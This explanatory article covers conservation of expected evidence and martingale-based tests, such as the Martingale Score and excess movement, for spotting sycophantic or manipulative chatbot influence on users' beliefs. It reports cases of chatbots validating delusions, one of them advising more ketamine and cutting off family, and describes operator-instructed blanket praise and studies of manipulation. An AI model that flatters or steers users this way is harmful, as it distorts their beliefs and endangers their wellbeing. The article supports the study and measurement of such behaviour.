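# Conservation of expected evidence as a test for manipulative AI influence on beliefs

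## What is conservation of expected evidence?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory about changes in confidence. Someone about to learn something relevant to a belief will usually expect their confidence in it to change. The theorem states that the possible changes, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is, must sum to zero. Otherwise, the person would already have a reason to be more or less confident, and should have adjusted before learning anything. Some AI researchers have taken up the theorem because it might let them identify faults in how beliefs change without first settling which beliefs are right.

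*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, Torres believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

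Outsiders could tell that Torres had gone wrong, but most long conversations with a chatbot can't be checked this way. A person might talk for weeks about whether a marriage can be saved or a business idea is any good, and come away far more confident. Nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether the person became more confident because of good arguments or because the chatbot agreed with everything. Could the way their confidence changed be enough to show that something is wrong?

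Economists have asked the same question about people in general. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. An observer can ask whether a rational person's beliefs would move like that without knowing who will win or having a view on what the news should have meant to her.

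### The theorem and its proof

In this setting a probability is a degree of belief, running from 0 for a claim the person is sure is false to 1 for a claim they are sure is true. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before a message, a conversation or a reasoning step, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

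$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Evidence raises the probability of H to the extent that H made the evidence likelier. A person who always revises beliefs by this rule is a Bayesian.

Before looking, the person does not know whether E will turn up, so there are two posteriors they might end with. The theorem says that the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the prior:

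$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The proof takes two lines:

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E)$$
$$\phantom{P(H)} = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The first line holds because E either happens or does not, and the second applies the definition of conditional probability to each term. The result also holds for a chatbot's reply, which can take far more than two forms, because the average of a quantity's conditional averages is its overall average (the law of total expectation). Let $1_H$ equal 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, so that its expected value is P(H). Then for any message M, $\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid M)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}[1_H \mid M]] = \mathbb{E}[1_H] = P(H)$.

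Suppose an amateur mathematician is 80% confident in a new formula and plans to check it on a computer. If the formula is right, the check will succeed 95% of the time (the other 5% allows for programming slips). If it is wrong, the check will still succeed 70% of the time, because the formula is a decent approximation. The overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the mathematician's confidence to 0.76/0.90, or about 84.4%, and a failure lowers it to 0.04/0.10, or 40%. A 90% chance of gaining about 4.4 percentage points balances a 10% chance of losing 40, since each works out to 4 points when multiplied by its probability. The expected posterior is therefore 80%, the same as the prior.

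This mathematician would be right to bet nine to one that their confidence is about to rise. People often summarise the theorem, wrongly, as saying that they can't predict which way their beliefs will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models reason, gives this summary informally, though its formula correctly uses the average change. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) lists the summary as the first mistake and gives an extreme case. Someone believes a universal law that a single counterexample would refute. Each time they look for a counterexample and find none, they should grow slightly more confident, and they can predict this rise with as much confidence as they have in the law itself. The small chance of a large drop balances the likely small gains. The summary is exactly right only in symmetric cases, where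 the person starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. So if a chatbot user's confidence rises after nine messages out of ten, that alone doesn't violate the theorem, because the sizes of the changes also matter.

### Yudkowsky's essay and the witch trials

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, but the theorem is much older and follows directly from the rules of probability. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states it as "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence." As a result, no choice of experiment or expert lets a person legitimately expect to become more confident in a theory on average.

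Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who, according to German History in Documents and Images, published his attack on witch-hunting, the *Cautio Criminalis*, anonymously in 1631. Spee had heard the confessions of many condemned women and knew how the courts reasoned. In the English translation at Sacred Texts, the suspect is a poor woman named Gaia. The court would take a bad life as proof of her guilt, but also a good one, since witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. In prison, both fear and calm were signs of guilt. If she fled after someone denounced her, the court took that as proof, and if she stayed, it concluded that the devil had held her back.

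Suppose a judge thinks it 30% likely that Gaia is a witch, and will move to 50% whether she is said to have led a bad life or a good one. The average of the two posteriors is 50% however likely each answer is, which doesn't match the prior of 30%. The judge cannot hold the prior at 30% and treat both answers as incriminating, but can fix the inconsistency by starting at 50% or by letting one of the answers count in Gaia's favour.

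Yudkowsky points out that an onlooker at a single trial hears only one branch of the dilemma, so "witches pretend to be good" may sound shrewd. Spee could see the fault because he had sat with many of the accused and had heard all the branches. This matters for testing conversations because a chatbot's replies can have the same structure. Suppose the amateur mathematician reports that the check succeeded, and the chatbot calls this strong confirmation. Had the check failed, the chatbot would have replied that truly original ideas often defeat crude tests. A user who believes either reply gains confidence whether the check succeeds or fails. But the transcript contains only one of the replies, and that reply may look sensible.

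### From one update to a belief trajectory

A conversation produces a series of updates. The *belief trajectory* is the sequence of probabilities, $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, that one person gives the same claim over time. After each message the posterior becomes the prior for the next, so the theorem applies again at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything the person knows at time } t\,] = b_t$$

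This is called the *martingale property*. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is its current value, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Because the property holds at each step, it also holds over any number of steps. Someone who starts a three-week conversation at 60% should expect to finish it at 60% on average, even if they are certain they won't finish at exactly 60%.

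Augenblick and Rabin work through a case with two signals. A person starts with a belief of 1/2 and receives signals that point to the truth three times out of four. One favourable signal raises their belief to 3/4. The chance that the next signal is also favourable is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, and that signal would raise their belief to 9/10. The chance of an unfavourable signal is 3/8, and it would return their belief to 1/2. Their average belief after the second signal is therefore 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as before it.

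Another of their examples shows that a rational person's belief can move in only one direction over a whole trajectory. A politician wins an election if they get through three periods without a gaffe, and loses otherwise. The chance of a gaffe in each period is one half, so an onlooker initially gives the politician a 1/8 chance of winning. If no gaffe occurs, this estimate rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Someone shown only this run would see the estimate double at every step. But the other seven of the eight equally likely runs end at zero, and the average over all eight stays at 1/8. Conservation of expected evidence applies to the average over everything that might have happened, so tests of it generally pool many trajectories.

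The test also depends on what information the expectation uses. He and colleagues condition only on the current belief, so the average next change should be zero among all cases at 60%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents as they gather observations to find the best candidate, sets a stricter requirement by conditioning on the agent's whole history. Suppose half of the users now at 60% rose from 50% and will go on to 70%, while the other half fell from 70% and will go on to 50%. Their average next belief is 60%, so they pass the first check, but an observer who knows each user's last step can predict the next one every time.

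### Sycophancy, steering and manipulation

Three words for what an AI might do to its users recur in this literature, and researchers do not use any of them uniformly.

*Sycophancy* here means an AI's tendency to validate whatever view the user expresses. Chandra and colleagues trace it to training on human feedback, since users often reward answers they find agreeable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives a popular alternative definition from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which a sycophantic model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Applying that definition requires someone to know the truth. Measurements vary even more than definitions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some researchers count agreement with factual errors, while others count support for the user's side in a personal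 quarrel, support for the user's politics, or a failure to question the framing of a request for advice.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to a test that can be used without knowing the right answer. They argue that a model errs when it gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence, and that this should be judged by the support available at the time. Credible evidence sometimes points to a false answer, and an unsupported hunch is sometimes right. Their paper is about the model's beliefs, however, not the user's. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, propose a mechanism by which sycophancy affects the user's beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for new evidence about the world and becomes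 more confident without having received any.

*Steering* means pushing users toward a fixed conclusion, whatever they believed before. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had models do this by arguing for one chosen side of questions about public policy, finance and health, in experiments with 10,101 participants. A sycophantic chatbot has no chosen side. In Chandra and colleagues' model, it only backs whatever the user has just said, so it would encourage one user's fear of vaccines and another user's trust in them. If either user ends up certain, the conversation produced that certainty without anyone planning it.

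*Manipulation* is the hardest of the three to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several rival accounts and finds trouble with each:

- On one account manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, however, and most people would call them manipulative.
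- A related account has manipulation bypass or undermine the target's reason. Read strictly, this covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis. A looser reading takes in graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would condemn.
- Other philosophers treat it as trickery, which again leaves out nagging, or as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out deception.

Writers on AI also disagree about how to define manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four concepts: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it does so intentionally, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Only some of those definitions require the influence to serve the manipulator's ends. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's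 capacity to reason, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the person can examine.

None of these definitions mentions belief change that an observer could predict, so inferring manipulation from a belief trajectory requires an argument that the two are connected. Beliefs can change predictably without manipulation, as when Spee's judges violated conservation of expected evidence with no manipulator involved. Dorst argues in *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* that ideological sorting also makes people's beliefs change predictably, which can happen without AI. Manipulation can also leave beliefs unchanged, because the definition that Akbulut and colleagues use includes failed attempts. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was in changing people's beliefs and behaviour.

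A violation can occur even when the user reasons correctly. Chandra and colleagues describe a naive user who applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything the chatbot says but assumes the chatbot is impartial. The change this user expects in their own beliefs is always zero. Someone who knows how the chatbot picks its replies can still forecast which way the user will drift, because the theorem limits only what a person can expect of their own beliefs, given what they know.

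## When should a person's change of mind be unpredictable?

The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model and the onlooker who can forecast that user's drift may both reason correctly. They disagree only about which replies are likely.

Suppose a user thinks their business idea has a 50% chance of being good and asks a chatbot about it. The user believes the chatbot praises 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. Praise is then 55% likely and would raise the user's estimate to 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. Criticism would lower it to 0.10/0.45, or about 22%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each response, is 50%, as the theorem requires. But an observer who has read the operator's instructions, which tell the chatbot to praise every idea, expects the user to finish at 73%.

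Let Q(s) be the user's probability for reply s, P(s) the observer's, and b(s) what the user will believe after that reply. The user's own average, the sum of Q(s)b(s), equals their prior. So the change the observer expects is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,b(s) - \sum_s Q(s)\,b(s) = \sum_s \,[P(s) - Q(s)]\,b(s)$$

In the example this comes to 0.45 × 0.727 − 0.45 × 0.222, or about 23 percentage points. The sum must be zero when the user is right about how often each reply comes, and otherwise it is zero only if the errors happen to cancel.

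How often the chatbot gives each reply depends on how many such ideas are good and on how it answers good and bad ones. A researcher who averages over many users and claims can therefore rely on an average change in belief of zero only if the users know how likely the chatbot is to give each answer and have calibrated priors, meaning that claims they consider 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Users who start out overconfident will, on average, lose confidence even when the chatbot answers honestly.

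Augenblick and Rabin's standard case is a Bayesian whose prior matches the objective probability of the outcome before any news arrives, and who updates on the true probabilities of each signal. Their test therefore assumes that the person's prior was correct. But someone who misses a signal still passes, and so does someone whose beliefs the researcher records only every other period, because both look like a Bayesian who received less information or received it in larger pieces.

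Averaging over many people cannot replace averaging over many claims. If a thousand users ask an honest chatbot about the same false rumour, most of them should come to doubt it, and their average belief in it will fall even if each user began with a sensible prior.

### When the observer knows more

Whether a user's beliefs have the martingale property depends on what information is used to predict them. If they have it given what the user knows, they also have it for an observer who knows less, provided the observer can see the user's current belief and shares the user's probabilities. This is because the observer is averaging over cases that each have an expected change of zero. An observer who knows more than the user may be able to predict which way the user's belief will move.

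The observer may know more than the user about the chatbot, as with the instructions, or about the truth. Suppose the chatbot behaves as the user thinks, and the observer knows that the idea is bad. The observer expects praise only 30% of the time, so they expect the user to end at 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 22%, or about 37%. The observer can predict this fall, and it comes from the user learning something.

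Drift in a user's beliefs is evidence of irrationality only if the user could have predicted it from what they already knew, and this user couldn't have made either forecast. If they had also read the instructions, they would have known that the chatbot would praise any idea, and its praise should have left them at 50%. The case is harder if the user never saw the instructions but the chatbot praised all of their last twenty ideas. They have some evidence about the chatbot, and a Bayesian with any doubt about its impartiality would by now give its praise less weight.

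*Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) describes the same asymmetry in a model of researchers who learn under assumptions that may be false. It calls a learner misspecified when their model of how the data arise is wrong. An outsider who has the same prior but uses all the information correctly expects this learner's beliefs to violate the martingale property. The learner expects no violation, because they never question their own model.

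Too little trust can also cause drift. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a person receives signals and a description of how the source produces them, but doesn't fully believe the description. Every violation of the martingale property in this model takes one of three forms: beliefs move on average toward one particular answer, reinforce an extreme prior, or temper it. Reinforcement can arise because evidence against the person's view also makes them doubt the source, so they discount the evidence. A user does much the same when they discount an unwelcome answer because they recall that chatbots make things up. To an analyst who knows that the source is sound, this looks like entrenchment, where a person updates predictably further toward the side they already favour, but the person may only be cautious about a source they can't check.

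### The reflection principle and its exceptions

Philosophers usually put the question in the first person: should I now believe what I expect to believe later? Bas van Fraassen's paper "Belief and the Will" (1984) answered yes, with what he called the reflection principle:

$$P_{\text{now}}(H \mid P_{\text{later}}(H) = r) = r$$

Under the reflection principle, if all you learned about tomorrow was that you would be 90% confident in H, you should be 90% confident today. Averaging over the levels of confidence you might have tomorrow gives conservation of expected evidence, which requires your confidence today to equal your expected confidence tomorrow. But conservation can hold when reflection fails. Suppose a drug will make you certain of H or certain of its opposite, depending on a coin toss. If you are 50% confident in H now, your expected later confidence is also 50%, so conservation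 holds. Reflection fails because tomorrow's certainty would not be evidence about H, so learning of it now shouldn't change your confidence.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which describes a set of bets that a person would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Most of the following example comes from Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6, then hypothetical, turns out to be "scary smart", but meeting such a model would frighten them into saying 50%. Today they agree that if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so $30 looks like a good price.

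Two more trades complete the Dutch book. If GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will be willing to pay $45 to buy the ticket back, which leaves them $15 down whether or not the catastrophe happens. To cover the chance that it isn't, the bookmaker also sells them, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if GPT-6 is scary smart. That price is fair to someone who thinks this is 80% likely, as in Carlsmith's example. They now lose $13 if GPT-6 is scary smart and $8 if it isn't. A person who knows how they will react can predict that they will lose money either way.

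David Christensen objected in 1991 that such a loss shows only that two sets of opinions disagree. A married couple who share a bank account and disagree about the odds could lose money to the same kind of trades, but that wouldn't mean either spouse must adopt the other's view. Similarly, if a person's opinions today conflict with their opinions next week, the loss doesn't show which set is at fault.

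Sometimes the problem plainly lies with the later belief. In an example from William Talbott, someone who ate spaghetti tonight is sure of it but knows that in a year they will have forgotten. Their confidence is going to fall, but they have no reason to lower it now. Christensen imagines a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should expect to become sure of this, but should not believe it now. In Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, you are the prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan, who is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make you update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Carlsmith gives a more ordinary case, in which people with a flying phobia know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board, but shouldn't raise it in advance.

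Foreseen manipulation is another of these cases. Suppose the user with the business idea has read the chatbot's instructions, but knows from experience that warm praise wins them over anyway. They predict that by the end of the evening they will be 73% confident that the idea is good. The praise will come whether or not the idea is good, so their probability that the idea is good, given that they will be at 73%, is still 50%. If they deferred to their later self, they would let the chatbot persuade them before it had written anything. They should stay at 50%, and perhaps write that number down.

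A user who knows about the instructions can allow for them. If they do, the praise doesn't change their belief, they foresee no drift, and reflection holds again. The user can therefore foresee drift only if something will stop them from applying what they know now to their later judgment. They may forget the instructions, or three hours of encouragement may wear them down. In either case they will have lost something they have now, as in the examples of the dinner and the drug.

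It is hard to know whether to trust the present or future self. Carlsmith generally sides with the future self, who "has a lot more data", and treats the phobia as an exception that a person can recognise because they know their own biases. A user who thinks a chatbot's arguments are bad but expects to find them convincing may be foreseeing manipulation, or may be underrating the arguments. The failure of reflection shows that they don't regard the conversation as a way of learning, but they could be wrong about that.

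### The value of a conversation

Skyrms connects reflection to the question of whether to seek information at all. He starts from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 and that, he reports, Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. By a person's own lights, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change what they do. The reason is that choosing the best act separately for each possible result can't do worse than choosing one act for all of them:

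$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

Here g(k, j) is the value of act j if result k occurs, weighted by the probability of k.

Skyrms then argues that the theorem can hold even if the person learns no definite fact and only receives a vague impression or thinks the matter over. This matters for chatbots, because their arguments often rearrange what a user already knows. The theorem does require a condition with the form of van Fraassen's principle, which Skyrms reads as the person's belief that the coming change of mind is a legitimate way of learning. From this condition he derives that the expected later probability equals the present one, which is the martingale property for a single step. The value of acting on the best available option is a convex function of probability (its graph bends upward), so spreading beliefs out around an unchanged average cannot lower the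 expected value.

In the business idea example, the conversation's expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. Suppose investing gains $100,000 if the idea is good and loses $150,000 if it is bad. At a 50% chance of success, the user would decline, since the expected result is a loss of $25,000. They plan to invest only if the chatbot praises the idea. The user gives a 40% probability that the idea is good and will be praised, and a 15% probability that it is bad and will be praised, so they value the conversation at 0.40 × $100,000 − 0.15 × $150,000, or $17,500. The observer agrees that the idea has an even chance of being good, but knows that the chatbot will praise it either way. The observer therefore expects the user to invest in every case and values the conversation at −$25,000. The theorem establishes only that the conversation looks worth having beforehand on the user's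 own probabilities.

### What Molavi proved

In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) studies how much an analyst can conclude from people's beliefs alone, without knowing what they expected to hear. The setup favors the analyst. A large number of people start with the same prior about a fixed state of the world, receive independent signals from the same distribution, and interpret them in the same way. The analyst sees the prior and the exact distribution of posteriors, and tries to determine whether any set of expectations about the signals could make those people Bayesian.

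Almost always, one can. Molavi's main theorem is that beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant c such that, for every event A,

$$\text{average posterior of } A \;\le\; c \times \text{prior of } A$$

With finitely many possibilities, this condition rules out only assigning positive probability to something that had a prior probability of zero. For a yes-or-no claim with a prior strictly between 0 and 1, every distribution of posteriors passes.

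In Molavi's example, everyone begins 50% confident in a claim. A quarter of them rise to 80% and the rest become certain, so the average climbs to 95% and nobody moves down. They could still all be Bayesian. Suppose that beforehand they gave a 31.25% chance to the signal that leads to 80%, a 25% chance to the signal that leads to certainty, and a 43.75% chance to a third signal that would have proved the claim false. Their expected posterior was then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, but the third signal never came. Naive users of a chatbot that never criticises anything are in the same position, because they believed that criticism was possible and took its absence as good news.

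The martingale property becomes the exact test only in Molavi's second theorem, which also requires people to have correct beliefs about the distribution of signals, so that P(s) = Q(s) for every reply. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but they leave out this requirement. Without the requirement, a violation of the property doesn't show that anyone has broken Bayes' rule.

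Molavi takes a weaker condition from Shmaya and Yariv that lies between these two results. It lets people be wrong about how often signals occur, provided they treat as possible only signals that do occur. For a yes-or-no claim, this means that anyone who could change their mind in one direction must also be able to change it in the other. The people in Molavi's example fail this condition. The judge who would move from 30% to 50% whichever way Gaia had lived also fails it, unless he had imagined a third answer that would have counted in her favour.

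Almost any non-Bayesian way of updating produces the same beliefs as Bayesian updating with wrong expectations about the signals. Molavi's favourable assumptions make this negative result stronger, since an analyst with noisy reports from dissimilar people can rule out even less. Drift in the beliefs of a group of chatbot users could therefore come from poor reasoning or from wrong expectations about the chatbot, and an analyst can't tell which from the users' beliefs alone.

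People's forecasts of their own future beliefs might help explain why those beliefs drift predictably. Molavi notes that Bohren and Hauser study the case in which the analyst also has these forecasts. Researchers could ask chatbot users before a conversation how confident they expect to be afterwards, on average. If a user forecasts no change but then drifts in the same direction across many conversations, the more likely cause is a mistaken picture of the chatbot. A user who forecasts the drift already expects to violate conservation of expected evidence.

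### Common misuses

The direction of a change of mind can be predictable even when the person is reasoning well, as Demski's example of the universal law showed. Carlsmith adds, more generally, that future evidence will usually point toward the truth, so a person who thinks a claim is probably true should usually expect to grow more confident in it.

Demski takes up the slogan that "yes" requires the possibility of "no". A chatbot's praise can carry information even if the chatbot never criticises, contrary to what the slogan would imply, because the alternative to praise is any response without it, including silence. For example, if a chatbot praises good ideas and changes the subject when given a bad one, a user who notices the change of subject should lose some confidence in the idea.

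A related mistake is to ignore everything from a biased source. Demski admits to having done this for a while with "clever arguers", who settle on a conclusion first and then look for support. But a valid proof is valid whoever went looking for it. Demski's remedy is to estimate how strong a case such an arguer could make anyway, and then update on the difference. A stronger case than expected should raise the listener's confidence, and a weaker one should lower it, even if every point in it sounds favourable. An informed user, who allows for the possibility that the chatbot isn't impartial, could use this method to keep learning from one that argues for a fixed conclusion. If the user's estimate is right, the gains and losses in confidence again average out to zero.

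Carlsmith also shows that a person should never give more than a 1/x chance to their confidence later growing x times. They should give at most a 50% chance to its doubling, for example, and at most 10% to its growing tenfold. A higher chance would by itself raise the average of their possible future confidence levels above their current level. Carlsmith applied this kind of reasoning to his own published estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had also given a 65% chance to the relevant systems existing by then, which implied that his estimate would be only about 8% when he was faced with such systems. He expected to be far more worried than that, and concluded that the 5% was too low.

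For chatbot users, the limit is tightest on unlikely claims. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery should see at most a 1 in 45 chance of ever becoming 90% confident in it. One user reaching 90% proves little, since this can occasionally happen even when nothing has gone wrong. But if a tenth of such users reached 90%, some of them must have had miscalibrated priors, misunderstood the chatbot or updated incorrectly.

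The probability of repeated swings is also limited, as a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out. A rise from 20% to 30% can be at most 2/3 likely, and a fall from 30% back to 20% at most 7/8 likely. Ten such round trips in a row therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half a percent.

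## How is predictable belief change measured?

The martingale property covers every history of beliefs that a person could have, and in real data most histories turn up only once. Researchers therefore can't check it history by history. Instead they pick some feature of a person's beliefs so far and see whether it predicts the next change. If $f$ is any number calculated from those beliefs, the property requires that

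$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(b_0, \dots, b_t)\,(b_{t+1} - b_t)\,] = 0$$

For any one history, $f$ is a fixed number and the expected next change is zero, so their expected product is zero, and it stays zero when averaged over histories. Each choice of $f$ gives a different test, as Augenblick and Rabin point out. If the average product is clearly different from zero for one $f$, the beliefs don't have the martingale property, but an average of zero shows only that this $f$ doesn't predict the change.

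A failure on any of these tests may mean only that users had miscalibrated priors or misjudged how often the chatbot gives each reply.

### Mean drift and known targets

Setting $f = 1$ leaves the change itself. The *mean drift* is the average change of belief toward one side of a claim, which the researcher has to name. Suppose a phone company's chatbot pushes customers to answer "yes" when asked whether its new phone is worth the money, and "no" when asked whether a cheaper phone would do. If the researcher averages the answers as worded, the two pushes cancel. They add up only if the researcher recodes the answers so that a higher number always means the answer the company prefers.

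A researcher who knows the belief $b^*$ that someone wants users to reach can do better with $f = b^* - b_t$, the remaining distance to that belief. Suppose a shop wants customers to be 90% sure that an extended warranty is worth buying, and its chatbot moves each of them a tenth of the way there. Customers at 30% go to 36%, and customers at 70% go to 72%. Multiplying each group's remaining distance by its change in belief gives 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, with an average of 0.02. This gives more weight to customers far from the target, which helps when the influence moves them further. Augenblick and Rabin mention this test in a footnote and think it likely to beat their own at detecting motivated beliefs. However, the researcher must know what the answers mean to people and which one somebody has a motive to believe or promote.

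### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues wanted a test that works without a named side or a known target. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the prior:

$$\Delta b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the prior in case $i$, $\Delta b_i$ is the posterior minus the prior, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't account for. The *Martingale Score* is the least-squares estimate of the slope $\beta_1$:

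$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \overline{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \overline{b})^2}$$

The bars mark averages over all cases. In terms of the general formula, $f$ is the distance between a user's prior and the average prior, and the denominator only rescales the result. A score of 0.25 means that the gap between two users' beliefs grows by a quarter on average, for example from 40 points to 50. With a score of −0.25, the same gap would shrink to 30 points.

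He and colleagues prove that the slope is zero if the martingale property holds. The true slope is the covariance of change and prior divided by the variance of the prior, and the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(\Delta b, b) = \mathbb{E}[b\,\Delta b] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta b]$$

Under the martingale property, the expected change is zero for every prior, so its average over all priors, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta b]$, is also zero. The other term is zero too, since $\mathbb{E}[b\,\Delta b] = \mathbb{E}[b \cdot \mathbb{E}[\Delta b \mid b]] = \mathbb{E}[b \cdot 0] = 0$. The slope is therefore zero, provided that the priors vary. They also show that the estimate $M$ is correct on average and approaches the true slope as the number of cases grows. They use a t-test, which compares a score with its standard error, and count the score as significant if chance alone would produce one that far from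 zero less than 5% of the time.

They considered predicting only the direction of each change, but rejected this because it ignores the size of the change and gave results that looked random. It would also have been wrong in principle, since the amateur mathematician could predict the direction and still be reasoning well.

### Autocorrelation and the older test in economics

The last change in a person's belief might also predict the next one. Economists call this *autocorrelation*, and the test for it uses $f = b_t - b_{t-1}$. A positive average means that rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls, while a negative average means that changes tend to reverse.

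This test detects a pattern that the Martingale Score can't, in which some users at 60% are rising from 50% to 70% and the others are falling from 70% to 50%. The last change multiplied by the next is 0.1 × 0.1 for the rising users and −0.1 × −0.1 for the falling ones, so the average product is +0.01.

Economists used this test long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Since outsiders can't easily check that, he tested the weaker condition that a forecast uses all the information in the forecaster's own past forecasts. If so, revisions should not correlate with earlier revisions. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation. A forecaster who had just raised an estimate would probably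 raise it again, as if taking in the news gradually.

Slow updating of this kind may look like the effect of persistent persuasion. If a chatbot user's confidence rises by a few points after every message, the autocorrelation would be positive whether the chatbot is wearing them down or they are still absorbing a good argument from the first message.

Autocorrelation also depends on how often the researcher records beliefs. A swing that reverses after one message will show up if they record beliefs after each message, but may not if they record them once a day. The ordinary test also assumes that the size of belief changes doesn't vary with the belief, but people near certainty change their minds by less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the simple correlation test wrongly rejected Bayesian updating 67% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A version that allows for unequal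 variation largely fixed this. The proof by He and colleagues also assumes constant variation when deriving the precision of their slope, so a robust standard error would be safer there too.

### Excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin's own test starts from the idea that a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure how much a belief changes by its *movement*, the square of each change added up over time. They measure how unsure the person is by

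$$u_t = b_t(1 - b_t)$$

which is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the amount by which $u$ falls. *Excess movement* is the movement minus this reduction. For a single step it simplifies to a product of the same form as the others:

$$(b_{t+1} - b_t)^2 - [\,b_t(1-b_t) - b_{t+1}(1-b_{t+1})\,] = (1 - 2b_t)(b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

So excess movement is the test with $f = 1 - 2b_t$. (Augenblick and Rabin subtract the next belief from the current one, so they write $2b_t - 1$.) If the martingale property holds, expected excess movement is zero at every step, and so over any number of steps. This gives Augenblick and Rabin's main theorem, that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty whatever information the person receives.

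Suppose someone watches two fair coins land one after the other and keeps track of the chance that both come up heads. They start at 25%. If the first coin shows heads, they go to 50%, and then to 100% or 0%. In both cases the movement is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. If the first coin shows tails, they drop to 0% and stay there, with a movement of 1/16. The four possible sequences of tosses are equally likely, so

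$$\text{expected movement} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{5}{16} + \tfrac{5}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

The person's uncertainty falls from 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 to zero, so the reduction is also 3/16. Any other way of learning the answer for certain from the same starting belief would have the same expected movement.

Abigail's estimate of the Republicans' chances went from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%, a total movement of about 0.21. Her uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246. If she is a Bayesian with a calibrated prior, her expected movement over the entire campaign, including the jump when the result comes in, is only 0.228. She has already moved almost that much and is no closer to knowing who will win, though one trajectory like this could still be bad luck.

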